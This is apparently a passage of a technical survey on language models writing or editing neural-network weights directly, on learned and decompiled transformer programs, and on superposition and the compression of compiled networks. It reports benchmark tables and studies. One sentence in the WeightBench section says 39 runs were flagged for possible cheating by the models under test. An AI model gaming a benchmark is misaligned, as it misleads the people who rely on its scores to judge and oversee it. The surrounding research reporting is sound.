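| Repair a controller for a simulated car | 172,000 | no | no | from 0 of 256 to 1,024 of 1,024 | many trials |
| Write networks for three games | 20,000 | no | no | 1,000 episodes per game | many trials |
| Write a network for Go | 1.5 million | yes | up to 50 times | 2,000 games per opponent | many trials |
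| Stop Qwen from looping | 800 million | yes | up to 50 times | 7.9 to 48.1 per cent | many trials |

The networks Astra worked on from raw numbers alone had 172,000 weights or fewer. When it worked on a language model, it always had Python, and for the Qwen edit it could also run the model on practice problems.

Maier points out that Astra wrote only one network for each game and that the Qwen edit had one run for each budget of test runs, so even many trials don't show that the results are general. With 25 test runs instead of 50, the score on MATH-500 reached only 14.1 per cent. In the flattery test, guessing would produce three correct choices between two models one time in eight. In the language test, Astra gave its answers only 48 to 62 per cent confidence, though it also identified exactly the heads that copy earlier text, using an already published method. Maier's main complaint is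 that Astra designed a strategy and compiled it into weights, but the result was not compared with the obvious baseline of the same strategy written as ordinary code.

### Twenty unpublished games

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, ran that comparison on 20 families of puzzle games that Lehmann wrote and never published, so no model could have seen them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to, for example, find a path through a maze or match colours within a limited number of moves. Each family has 6 to 12 levels, and most have ten visual styles that change the colours and how objects are drawn but not the rules.

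Nine language models each received the source code of a game, with the solutions, about half the levels and half the styles removed, and had to produce a player for the missing levels. A player succeeded if it finished a level in at most ten moves more than three times the length of the shortest solution. Each language model produced three kinds of player.

- **Weights for a fixed network.** Lehmann designed one network with 57,289 weights for all the games. It detects local patterns, combines them along rows and columns, and then applies the same small layer 128 times, so that information can spread across the grid as it must when searching a maze. The writer supplied every weight.
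- **A network of the writer's own design.** The writer chose the arrangement of layers, within limits on size and computation, and supplied the weights.
- **A Python program.**

For both kinds of network, the writer sent a short program that constructed the weights. Lehmann did not allow the program to train, fit, search or simulate the game. Writers could revise their work up to three times after seeing how it did on the levels they had. Lehmann also tested "bounded" programs, which had roughly the same limits on loops and computation as the networks. The table shows how often the four strongest writers' players solved new levels, as a percentage of attempts.

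| Writer | Fixed network, one reply | Fixed network, with feedback | Own network, with feedback | Bounded program, with feedback | Python, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 56 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 43 | 84 | 91 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 36 | 68 | 87 | 97 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 21 | 33 | 74 | 87 | 98 |

Two strategies that ignore the screen rarely worked. Repeating the solution of the most similar known level succeeded in 2.5 per cent of attempts, and the best repeating pattern of moves in 3.9 per cent. The written networks therefore do respond to the screen. They did almost as well with new visual styles as with familiar ones, but worse with harder rules. Averaged over the four writers, the fixed network solved 89 per cent of attempts on easy games, 40 per cent on medium ones, 27 per cent on hard ones and none on the single very hard game.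 Python programs solved between 96 and 99 per cent at every difficulty level.

When Lehmann trained the fixed network on every level, including those hidden from the writers, it solved 90 per cent of the same attempts. Suitable weights therefore existed, which met the existence test, but the writers fell short on the writing test. Most of their gain with a free design came from choosing the arrangement of layers. When Lehmann let them rearrange the fixed network's operations, success rose by 29 points, and extra operations such as multiplication added six more.

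The fixed network did much worse when trained only on the levels that the writers saw, scoring at most 11 per cent on new levels. A trained network that had solved 92 per cent of attempts on familiar levels fell to 13 per cent when the same levels appeared in a new style. This comparison favours the writers, though, because they had the rules in the source code, while the trained networks had only 15 to 30 starting positions per game and variations on them.

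Lehmann describes the written networks as "programs in network form". In the networks that the four strongest writers designed themselves, 93 per cent of the weights are zero, and 90 per cent of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. In the fixed network, 97 per cent are zero. Many of the nonzero weights implement logic. For example, 1 − min(ReLU(*x*), 1) gives 1 when *x* is 0 and 0 when *x* is 1, which is a NOT. Multiplying two yes-or-no values gives an AND.

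Lehmann also compared networks with Python programs for every pairing of a writer with a game, using players written in one reply. Whenever a network solved at least half of its attempts, the same writer's program for that game did too. This held in all 19 such cases for the fixed network and all 51 for the writers' own designs. Where the program failed, the fixed network solved 2 per cent of attempts and the writers' own designs solved 6 per cent. As Lehmann notes, this doesn't prove that the writers start from a program, since any format harder than Python would give the same pattern.

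When Lehmann asked Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to repair networks that PPO had trained badly, the models changed more than 99.9 per cent of the weights in 21 of 23 cases, effectively replacing the networks. The resulting networks played about as well as the new ones the models wrote.

The network format saved no time in these games. A written network took about 36 milliseconds per move on one processor thread, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for a Python program. The written weights were also fragile, and further training ruined them.

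Lehmann's rules partly explain this. A writer who is not allowed to fit anything to data has little choice but to build something like a program. The games also suit programs, since their source code specifies exactly how every object looks. The order was the same on 25 public games, which were harder. The fixed network succeeded in at most 8 per cent of attempts, the writers' own networks in 13 to 42 per cent, and Python programs in 43 to 75 per cent.

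### WeightBench

Lehmann tested one kind of writing in depth. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) covers more kinds of work, with 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The tasks fall into five groups: reading weights, repairing a network, telling an impossible repair from a difficult one, writing a network from zeros, and shrinking a network without any data. The benchmark blocks training and limits how often a language model may run the network.

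Scores run from 0 to 1. Each starts as the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved, then shrinks if the edit harmed other abilities, changed many weights or used up the allowed computation. An edit that achieves half of the possible improvement, lowers the network's other test scores by 10 per cent and uses its whole allowance of weight changes and computation scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.32.

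| Tasks | Number | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Repairing | 13 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Spotting impossible repairs | 5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Writing from zeros | 6 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Shrinking | 8 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

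GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the repair tasks. On the 38 tasks that all five models attempted, it averaged 0.57 and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.55. These figures are lower bounds because the automatic audit flagged 39 runs for possible cheating, and flagged runs score zero until a person reviews them, which nobody had done.

Tasks that start from all-zero weights separate strong models from weak ones most clearly, and the best models score above 0.8 on them. The same models do much worse when they must change a trained network, particularly a language model. The Claude models score about 0.5 on impossible repairs, which is what random guessing would give, so they could not tell from the weights whether an ability was blocked or missing. Some tasks may also be too hard for anyone under these rules, since half of the reference solutions rely on help the models did not get, such as fitting with gradients.

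### What a person still has to specify

The earlier methods required a person to have a mechanism in mind, but Astra received only the rules of Breakout and chose the strategy itself.

The description can also be in plain English. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) generated 30 random specifications of familiar kinds, including check-digit schemes, calendars and tax schedules, and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. They proved that 25 of the resulting networks give the right answer on every permitted input. The other five, all tax schedules, were within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole dollar.

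Such proofs are feasible because most of the written weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic adds whole numbers without rounding as long as the total stays below about 16.8 million, so a computer can check the network's exact behaviour. One of their earlier networks validates 16-digit card numbers. There are 10¹⁶ possible numbers, too many to test, but each digit adds between 0 and 9 to a running total, so the total can take only 145 values. Checking those covers every card number. A network without such a proof can contain an unnoticed mistake. Another network, which gives the day of the week, was at first a day out for every date because the language model that wrote it had recalled one constant incorrectly.

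Bhattacharjee and colleagues remark that when a rule is used on its own, a program is simpler than a network. All of their tasks have such a program, as do Lehmann's games, while the language classifiers that models have written rely on hand-designed features. The Turing Institute researchers asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. The result averaged 50 per cent accuracy, whereas comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82 per cent. So far, language models have worked out procedures and written weights, which people previously did, but they have not made it possible to write networks for tasks where no procedure is known.

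A person might instead describe the task with examples. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), an editor model receives sixteen worked examples and may run the target language model up to fifty times before changing the target's weights. This method works for tasks that nobody can state as a rule, but the target is already a trained language model, and the examples replace the specification that a designed network would have.

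When a language model chooses the mechanism, the person also has to find out what it chose. The model's own explanation is a good start, at least in small networks. Lehmann took five strong networks written by language models, predicted the effect of switching off parts that the model had described, and then tested the predictions. Fourteen of 17 were right. In one maze game, switching off the part that the model had called a flood fill (a search that spreads outwards from one cell) cut the success rate from 97 per cent to zero.

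## Programs found by training and then read as code

Every written network described so far began with a procedure that a person or a language model could state. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead tried to learn the procedure from examples. They restricted a transformer so that its trained weights always correspond to a program, used gradient descent to choose the weights, and then converted this learned transformer program into Python. This is the reverse of Tracr, which compiles a program into weights.

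### Restrictions that make weights readable

The conversion works because each part of the network can do only a few things.

- **Named variables.** Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, as in Tracr. At the start there are two variables, the token and its position. Every head and MLP adds a new variable and never overwrites an old one.
- **Heads that read single variables.** A head has three switches, for its query, its key and its value. Each switch selects exactly one variable.
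- **A matching rule.** Each head has a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each query value and a single 1 in each row. The 1 marks the key value that this query looks for. The head copies from the nearest matching position, or from the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token if there is no match.
- **MLPs as lookup tables.** An MLP reads two variables and returns a new one. If each variable has ten possible values, a table of 100 rows describes the MLP completely.

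Some heads count matching positions instead of copying from one. At the end, a classifier scores each possible answer by adding up one weight for each variable's current value, then picks the answer with the highest score. These weights remain ordinary decimal numbers.

The matching rule is stricter than RASP's selectors, which let a query match many key values. A head therefore cannot easily select every smaller number, as RASP's sorting program does. Friedman and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which gave similar accuracy but made the programs harder to understand.

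### Training a network of switches

Gradient descent adjusts parameters in small steps, so it can't directly train a choice between discrete options. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a score for each option and let the network use a mixture of options until late in training.

Suppose a head's query can be either the token or the position, and their scores are 1 and 0. Training divides the scores by a temperature and applies softmax. At a temperature of 3, the query is 58 per cent token and 42 per cent position, and at 0.1 it is 99.995 per cent token. The temperature falls from 3 to 0.01 during training. Training also adds random noise to the scores, so that it keeps sampling both options. With these scores, the noise puts the position ahead in 27 per cent of draws.

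After training, a rounding step keeps the highest-scoring option for every switch and every row of a matching rule. A converter then mechanically writes the Python, turning each matching rule into a series of `if` statements and finding each MLP's table by running the MLP on every possible pair of inputs.

### A recovered program

The first test was a small in-context learning task, in which the network must use a pattern that appears only in its input. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in a1b2b2a. The network must return the number that followed that letter earlier, here 1, or "unknown" if the letter has not occurred before. A network with two layers and one head per layer got every test example right. Its program is short (names changed and repetitive lines left out).

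```
def match_1(here, there):
    if here == 2: return there == 1
    if here == 3: return there == 2
    # ... the same pattern up to 7
    if here in {0, 8}: return there == 7
    if here in {1, 9}: return there == 0

previous = copy_nearest(tokens, match_1, positions, positions)

def match_2(letter, earlier):
    if letter == "a": return earlier == "a"
    # ... likewise for b, c and d

answer = copy_nearest(tokens, match_2, tokens, previous)
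```

The first head copies the token one place to the left into a variable called `previous`.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| `previous` | BOS | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

At the final a, the second head attends to position 2 because `previous` is a there, and it copies the 1. Interpretability researchers had already found this two-step method in ordinary language models and call it an induction head.

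One line wrongly makes position 9 look at position 0 instead of position 8. The error does no harm, because position 9 always holds a letter and the second head uses only the numbers. Training therefore did not correct it, and a person reading the code has to work out that it doesn't matter.

### Accuracy on algorithms and on language

Friedman and colleagues then trained programs for the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used for RASP, with inputs of up to eight tokens (16 for brackets). Five programs got more than 99 per cent of tokens right. The double histogram program got 98.4 per cent and the most-frequent program only 75.7 per cent. The learned programs were larger than hand-written ones. For reversing and sorting, the best networks had three layers with eight heads each, while the RASP solutions need two layers with one head each. The reversing program was 1,893 lines of Python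 long, or 713 after automatic pruning.

Ordinary transformers did better than the learned programs on most tasks, but not on the two histogram tasks, where the programs' built-in counting heads probably helped. Accuracy fell for both when the inputs grew to 16 tokens and the vocabulary to 16 symbols, but it fell much further for the programs. In the hardest setting, they were more than 50 points behind.

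The restrictions do not explain most of this, because people can write programs within them that solve these tasks perfectly. Friedman and colleagues tested this on reversing sequences, with 16 tokens and 16 symbols. Trained from random weights, three small networks got about 24 per cent of tokens right. When the researchers set the matching rules and the choice of variables by hand and left the rest to training, two networks reached 99.9 per cent and the third reached 80.8. Training could find the MLP's table, which was a subtraction, but it rarely found the attention patterns.

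The programs did better on language tasks. One task was to decide whether each word in a news sentence belongs to the name of a person, place, organisation or something else. The others were to classify sentences. The simple baseline gives each word its most common label in the first task and ignores word order in the others.

| Task | Simple baseline | Ordinary transformer | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
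| Names in news text (F1 score) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Type of question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Objective or subjective sentence | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The F1 score combines the share of names found with the share of reported names that are correct. The table is weak evidence about harder language problems, because the transformers are small and started from ready-made word vectors, and the baseline almost matches them on three of the tasks. Nobody has a complete rule for recognising names, so no compiler could have produced the network that does it. The program first sorts 10,000 words into groups. One group contains Australia, France, Spain and England, and another contains "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". A head copies the previous word's group, and the classifier raises the score for a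 place name if that group is the one with "at". A person can follow each step, but the knowledge is in the groups and the classifier weights, which came from training.

### When the code is readable but wrong

Accuracy per token overstates how often a program is right, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 programs and counted how often the whole answer was right. They then changed the training examples for several tasks and searched for inputs on which the best programs still failed. The table gives percentages for the best network on each task.

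| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right | Whole answers, after changes | Failures found at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Sorting | 100 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 | yes |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 | yes |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 | yes |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100 | none |
| Most frequent | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 | yes |
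| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 | yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 | yes |

The additions use numbers of at most two digits, and one of the final programs gives 31 instead of 41 for 19 + 22. Hand-set networks with a few dozen parameters add ten-digit numbers almost without error.

The histogram program shows how readable code can help explain and fix an error. The first version got every test answer right, but a search found that it reported six instead of seven at each position when given seven 4s in a row. The code counted correctly to seven, but the classifier could not output seven because it took its list of possible answers from the training data, which contained no example with that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts and retrained. All five new networks then gave the right answer on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven symbols, so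 the program is known to be correct for that range.

The most-frequent task, in which the program must list the distinct tokens in order of frequency, shows the limits of reading these programs as code. On the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4 the answer should be 4 3 1, but the program returned 4 4 1. One head correctly counted four 4s. At the second output position, the scores without this count were 15.9 for the answer 3 and 15.8 for the answer 4. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so the program chose 4. Lee and colleagues could trace this one mistake, but they did not recover the ranking method from the program's 2,145 lines and 96 heads and MLPs. After retraining, the program returned 4 1 1.

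Rounding also reduces accuracy. One addition network got 90.5 per cent of sums right while it still used mixtures of options, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2 per cent right. On the double histogram task, five runs all passed 99.89 per cent during training, but four lost accuracy as the temperature fell, and the worst ended at 32 per cent.

### Formulas in place of tables

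A learned program treats a number from 1 to 10 as ten separate categories, so its MLPs become lookup tables. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which stores each number as a single numerical value. Each entry of its residual stream holds one variable, each head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP takes two numbers and returns one. Training again lowers a temperature until every choice is all or nothing.

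The extraction then tests whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest number among the last few. For each MLP, it records inputs and outputs and runs symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits them.

One task was to decide whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code computed *v* = 3.57(*y* − 0.41)(*x* − 0.41) − 0.61, where *x* is the current bit and *y* the previous one, and returned −0.56*v* + 0.17*x* + 0.17*y*. Multiplied out, this is about 0.01 + 0.99*x* + 0.99*y* − 2.00*xy*, which up to rounding equals *x* + *y* − 2*xy*. That expression is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree.

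The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for an earlier method that used recurrent networks. They also handled five physical and averaging tasks with continuous values, which the earlier method cannot handle. Accuracy was lowest, at 2 per cent, on a simulation of a charged particle in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rule their formula search could not express, so the benchmark favours their method.

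The researchers also influenced which algorithm training found. To take the larger of two numbers, the network normally learned a formula in its MLP. Without MLPs, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number. In a simulated spring, the usual solution computes each position from the previous two. When the researchers hid those two positions, training found an equivalent formula that uses the position three steps back.

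### Reading programs out of ordinary transformers

All of these networks had a special design, but *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) started from small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the usual way and translated them into a dialect of RASP called D-RASP.

The entries of an ordinary residual stream have no labels, so Huang and colleagues multiply matrices together to get tables whose rows and columns do. In the first layer, a head's score for two positions depends only on their tokens and indices. The product of the embedding, query and key matrices is therefore a table with a row and a column for every token, and three similar tables cover the pairs that involve indices. The translation is exact if a fixed linear step can replace normalisation, which it nearly can in many of these models.

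Later layers read every combination of earlier outputs, so adding layers makes the program much longer. The program for a one-layer model that finds the most frequent symbol in a string had 56 lines, and the program for a four-layer model had 16,201,616. The method then removes every part that hardly affects the output and, where it can, replaces the remaining tables with simple ones, such as "the key equals the query". Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which compute how often each symbol occurs and pick the most frequent one.

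Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if a short program matched the model's answers on at least 90 per cent of inputs. They trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Decompilation succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a model still worked with the longer inputs. For formal languages, such as sets of balanced brackets, it succeeded for 9 of 14 such models. It failed for all six tasks on which no model worked with the longer inputs.

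These results suggest that ordinary training, without any restrictions, can produce a short program, at least on small tasks. But the 90 per cent threshold allows some disagreement between program and model, and the researchers kept only the model that generalised best for each task. They think a whole language model is unlikely to fit a simple RASP program, but it may contain smaller programs for particular jobs.

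### Searching for the program without a network

Training a network may be unnecessary if the aim is to find a program. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026), Jiang, Hague and colleagues search for the program directly. They use C-RASP, a version of RASP whose main operation counts the earlier positions where a condition holds. Andy Yang and David Chiang had already shown how to compile such programs into transformers. The bracket check takes four rules in C-RASP and uses plain counts, where Tracr's version uses fractions.

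```
opened   = count("[")
closed   = count("]")
too_many = opened < closed
accept   = count(too_many) == 0 and opened == closed
```

The search, called simulated annealing, randomly changes a program one rule at a time. It keeps a change that lowers a penalty for wrong answers and program length, and early on it sometimes keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck. With 1,000 example strings per language, it found a program with no mistakes on training or test strings for 13 of 18 languages, in at most 91 seconds each. It took 1.6 seconds to find a program that recognises strings of even length. A transformer trained on the same language for almost 18 minutes reached 69 per cent accuracy, even on strings no longer than its training examples. The search failed on languages that C-RASP cannot express. It reached at most 83 per cent on parity, because C-RASP can test whether a position is odd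 but not whether a count is.

Jiang and colleagues can also prove that two C-RASP programs accept the same strings, of any length. They translate both programs into Lustre, a language for writing control software, and run an existing checker. If the programs differ, the checker returns a string that only one of them accepts, and the search adds it to its examples. This loop found a proven equivalent for 15 of the 18 languages within 300 seconds when it had a correct program to match, and succeeded for 11 when it had only examples and a partial rule.

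Proofs for every length are much stronger than the check of 335,922 short inputs. For the double histogram, Lee and colleagues' solver took about 100 minutes on inputs of six symbols and had not finished after eight hours on inputs of seven. But a proof needs something to check against, and in the first loop that was a correct program someone had already written.

Programs this short also let a reader catch mistakes. In the printed list, the program for "contains at least one a" counts the b's.

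### Chosen form, found content

In most of this work, people chose the form of the network's parts and an optimiser found the content. Friedman and colleagues specified that a head would read one variable and apply one rule, and training determined which ones. Huang and colleagues chose the form only after training, when they translated the network.

This can be seen as a practical middle way. The form guarantees in advance that the result can be converted into code. In the histogram example, this let Lee and colleagues repair a fault and check the repair on every short input, which few trained networks allow. The method also produces working networks for tasks such as name recognition, for which nobody could write the program.

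One can also see the method as a concession that people cannot specify the weights themselves. It seems least necessary where its results are easiest to understand. For tasks with a known short program, people wrote the program by hand within the same restrictions, and training often failed to find it. For tasks with no known program, such as finding names in news text, training produced one, but it consisted of groups of words and decimal scores, not a rule that someone could state and reuse.

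The choice of form also limits what training can find. People learned a way to add with cosines by studying networks trained on modular addition. A transformer program trained on the same task could instead store the answer for every pair of numbers in an MLP's lookup table, and its Python code would contain that table. An ordinary network might find a better method, but someone would have to work out what it was, as Huang and colleagues' procedure does for small models.

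The concession is only partial, because people can also supply some of the content. Friedman and colleagues hand-set the attention patterns for reversing, and they had to know only the part of the method that training could not find.

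## Why compiled networks take more room than they need

Like Tracr's compiled networks, learned transformer programs use a separate dimension for each possible value of a categorical variable, so a person can tell what any entry means. The networks are also far larger than the procedures they carry out, so judging designability by the resources a network needs depends on how much of that size a better design could remove.

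### One dimension for every value

Suppose a program combines two variables, each with *n* possible values, in one elementwise operation. The residual stream needs 2*n* dimensions to hold them, and the MLP needs a neuron for each of the *n*² pairs. Each neuron has one input weight and one output weight for every dimension of the stream, but it uses only three of them, two to detect the pair and one to write the result.

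| Values per variable | Stream dimensions | Neurons | Weights | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 4,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 4 million | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 million | 4 billion | 3 million |

The last row is the three-digit multiplication table from the first section. A third variable would multiply the number of neurons by *n* again. The workaround for joining selectors with "or" takes even more room because it stores the pairs themselves in the stream, so two variables with 1,000 values each would need a million dimensions at every position. Lindner and colleagues call this an impediment to scaling such circuits very far.

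Small programs waste space too. In the 14-dimensional network that computes the fraction of x's so far, the head's score table and the table that maps its values to outputs have 14 × 14 entries each, and the single neuron has 14 input weights and 14 output weights. Of these 420 numbers, 19 are nonzero. The total leaves out the attention part and the MLP that do nothing.

Tracr reserves a variable's dimensions in every layer, even after its last use, whereas an ordinary compiler reuses a processor's registers once the program has finished with a value. Tracr also assigns operations to layers by rules of thumb, although Lindner and colleagues point out that a constraint solver could search for a smaller arrangement.

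C-RASP, the version of RASP that counts earlier positions, avoids the growth with *n*. Its variables are either true-or-false values or counts, so none of them needs a dimension for each value. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) use a rule from Yang and Chiang's compiler that a program with *m* variables fits into a transformer of width 2*m* plus a constant. Their bracket checker has nine variables, so it fits into 18 dimensions plus a few more, however long the input is. They note that this is an upper bound and that nearly orthogonal encodings might need fewer dimensions.

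Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite a theorem that a transformer with *k* layers and fixed-precision numbers can recognise a language if and only if a C-RASP program of depth *k* defines it. Any extra layers in a compiled network therefore come from the compiler or from a program that is deeper than necessary.

### Storing variables in overlapping directions

Trained networks are thought to save width through superposition. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles, but many more that are nearly at right angles. For example, three yes-or-no variables in two dimensions could have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The stored vector is the sum of the directions of the variables that are on. The dot product of that vector with a variable's direction gives the readout for that variable.

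| Variables on | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 readings in the second row are interference caused by the overlap between directions. A neuron that fires only above 0.25 removes this interference and gets the first three rows right. The last row can't be fixed, because its stored vector is the same as when nothing is on. Superposition therefore works only if few variables are on at once, a condition researchers call sparsity.

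It also needs a nonlinear step such as that threshold. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller case, with two variables stored in one dimension. As the variables become rarer, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

In a wide stream, the overlaps are small but numerous. If *k* variables with random directions are on in a stream of *d* dimensions, the interference in any one reading is typically about √(*k*/*d*), as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Ball and the Box*. With 1,000 dimensions and ten variables on, that is 0.1. A variable that is off then reads above 0.5, and so is mistaken for on, about three times in ten million. The stream could therefore hold a million variables and make a mistake on roughly one input in three. With 100 variables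 on, the interference is 0.32, and about 57,000 of the million would wrongly read as on.

Tracr's categorical variables are as sparse as possible, because exactly one value is on at a time. Ten entries of +1 or −1, like Loom's binary addresses, can distinguish 1,024 values. A code's dot product with itself is 10, and its dot product with any other code is at most 8, so a threshold of 9 separates them. The 1,000 dimensions in the last row of the first table could shrink to ten for each variable.

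### Compressing a compiled network

Lindner and colleagues tested how far a compiled network could shrink. They placed one matrix, *W*, between the layers and a narrower stream. *W* compresses whatever a layer writes into the narrow stream, and its transpose maps the stream back to the original labelled entries when a layer reads. They froze all the weights Tracr had produced and trained only *W*, penalising differences from the compiled network in the final output and in the output of every layer.

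Compressed to as few as six dimensions, the network for the fraction program did the task essentially as well as the original with 14. Below six it got worse. At width eight, *W* mostly gave the variables that matter, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, their own dimensions, though the first two partly shared theirs because they carry nearly the same information. It dropped the entries for a, b and c, which the program never uses. The five index values, of which only one is on at a time, overlapped. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not make this selection.

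Some of the remaining width may be unavoidable. At each position, the head must give exactly equal weight to that position and all earlier ones, and none to later ones. The query at position 1 must therefore score keys 0 and 1 the same and key 2 lower. If key 2 lay on the line through keys 0 and 1, any query that scored those two the same would give key 2 the same score. Key 2 therefore needs a new direction, and by the same reasoning so does every later key. Five positions take at least four dimensions. The flag and the result need one more each, which makes six, the width below which compression reduced accuracy. Lindner and colleagues do not give this explanation, and their trained network tolerates small errors, so the match may be a coincidence.

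A different design would avoid the problem by restricting each head to the current and earlier positions, as language models do. A head that spreads its attention evenly over those positions would need no indices, only a way to skip the beginning-of-sequence token.

The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled network, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's place in the sorted order. Tracr had given it one dimension per place, and the compressed network stored it as a single number. This takes less room, but it means that the compiler's labels no longer describe the network reliably. Compressing the network therefore loses some of the certainty about its mechanism that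 was the reason for compiling it.

### Computing with shared neurons

Compression narrows the stream but doesn't reduce the number of neurons. It is harder to tell whether neurons can also be shared, because each one has to compute something as well as hold it. Theorists mostly study the task of computing many ANDs of pairs of yes-or-no variables at once. The obvious design uses one neuron per AND, so covering every pair among 1,000 variables takes 499,500 neurons.

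*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the variables. The neuron counts how many of its variables are on, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so it fires if at least two are on. To find A AND B, the next step averages all the neurons connected to both. For example, there might be three such neurons, connected to {A, B, G}, {A, B, D, J} and {A, B, E}.

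- If A and B are on, all three neurons output 1, and the average is 1.
- If A and D are on, only the second neuron outputs 1. The average is 1/3, and the correct answer is 0.

With more neurons per pair, the accidental contributions average out. Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of variables, *m*, as long as few variables are on at once and a small error is acceptable. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number grows roughly as √*m* (their abstract gives the larger figure *m*^(2/3)). Errors build up over many such layers, so they put an error-correcting layer after each one. This lets a network of width *d* imitate a logic circuit with about *d*^1.5 gates in each layer. They also prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, every AND can already be computed as a weighted sum of the neurons.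 Dugan and colleagues relied on a similar property when they filled the gates of their fact-storing MLPs with random numbers.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to set a lower limit on how many neurons a network needs to compute a set of ANDs. Among 1,000 variables there are 499,500 possible ANDs, so naming one takes about 19 bits. A network that computes 1,000 chosen ANDs in a given order needs different weights for each possible choice, so its weights must hold about 19,000 bits. At eight bits per weight, that is about 2,400 weights, or one square matrix for about 49 neurons, compared with 1,000 neurons in the obvious design. In general, computing *m*′ ANDs takes at least on the order of √(*m*′ log *m*′) neurons. Storing the answers takes far fewer, because the number of neurons needed can grow with only the logarithm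 of *m*′.

By the same count, the obvious design wastes room only through its layout. Each of its 1,000 neurons has two nonzero input weights. Specifying two of 1,000 variables takes about 20 bits, so the positions of all the nonzero weights hold about 20,000 bits, hardly more than the minimum. The zeros around them take up the room, whereas a compact network packs the same information into a small matrix with few zeros.

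Adler and Shavit also give a recipe for writing such a network with about √*m*′ × log *m*′ neurons and no errors. In the simplest case, each AND gets its own random set of neurons, fed by both of its inputs. Each neuron subtracts 1, so it stays on only if both inputs are on. The sets overlap a little, which creates noise that further layers average out and cut off. The full recipe needs three techniques, depending on how many ANDs each input takes part in. Later work by Adler, Shavit and a colleague found the technique of giving each AND its own set in small trained networks. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Adler and Shavit's recipe reaches a higher capacity than that of Hänni and colleagues, nearly *d*² instead of *d*^1.5, because it applies a threshold after every stage.

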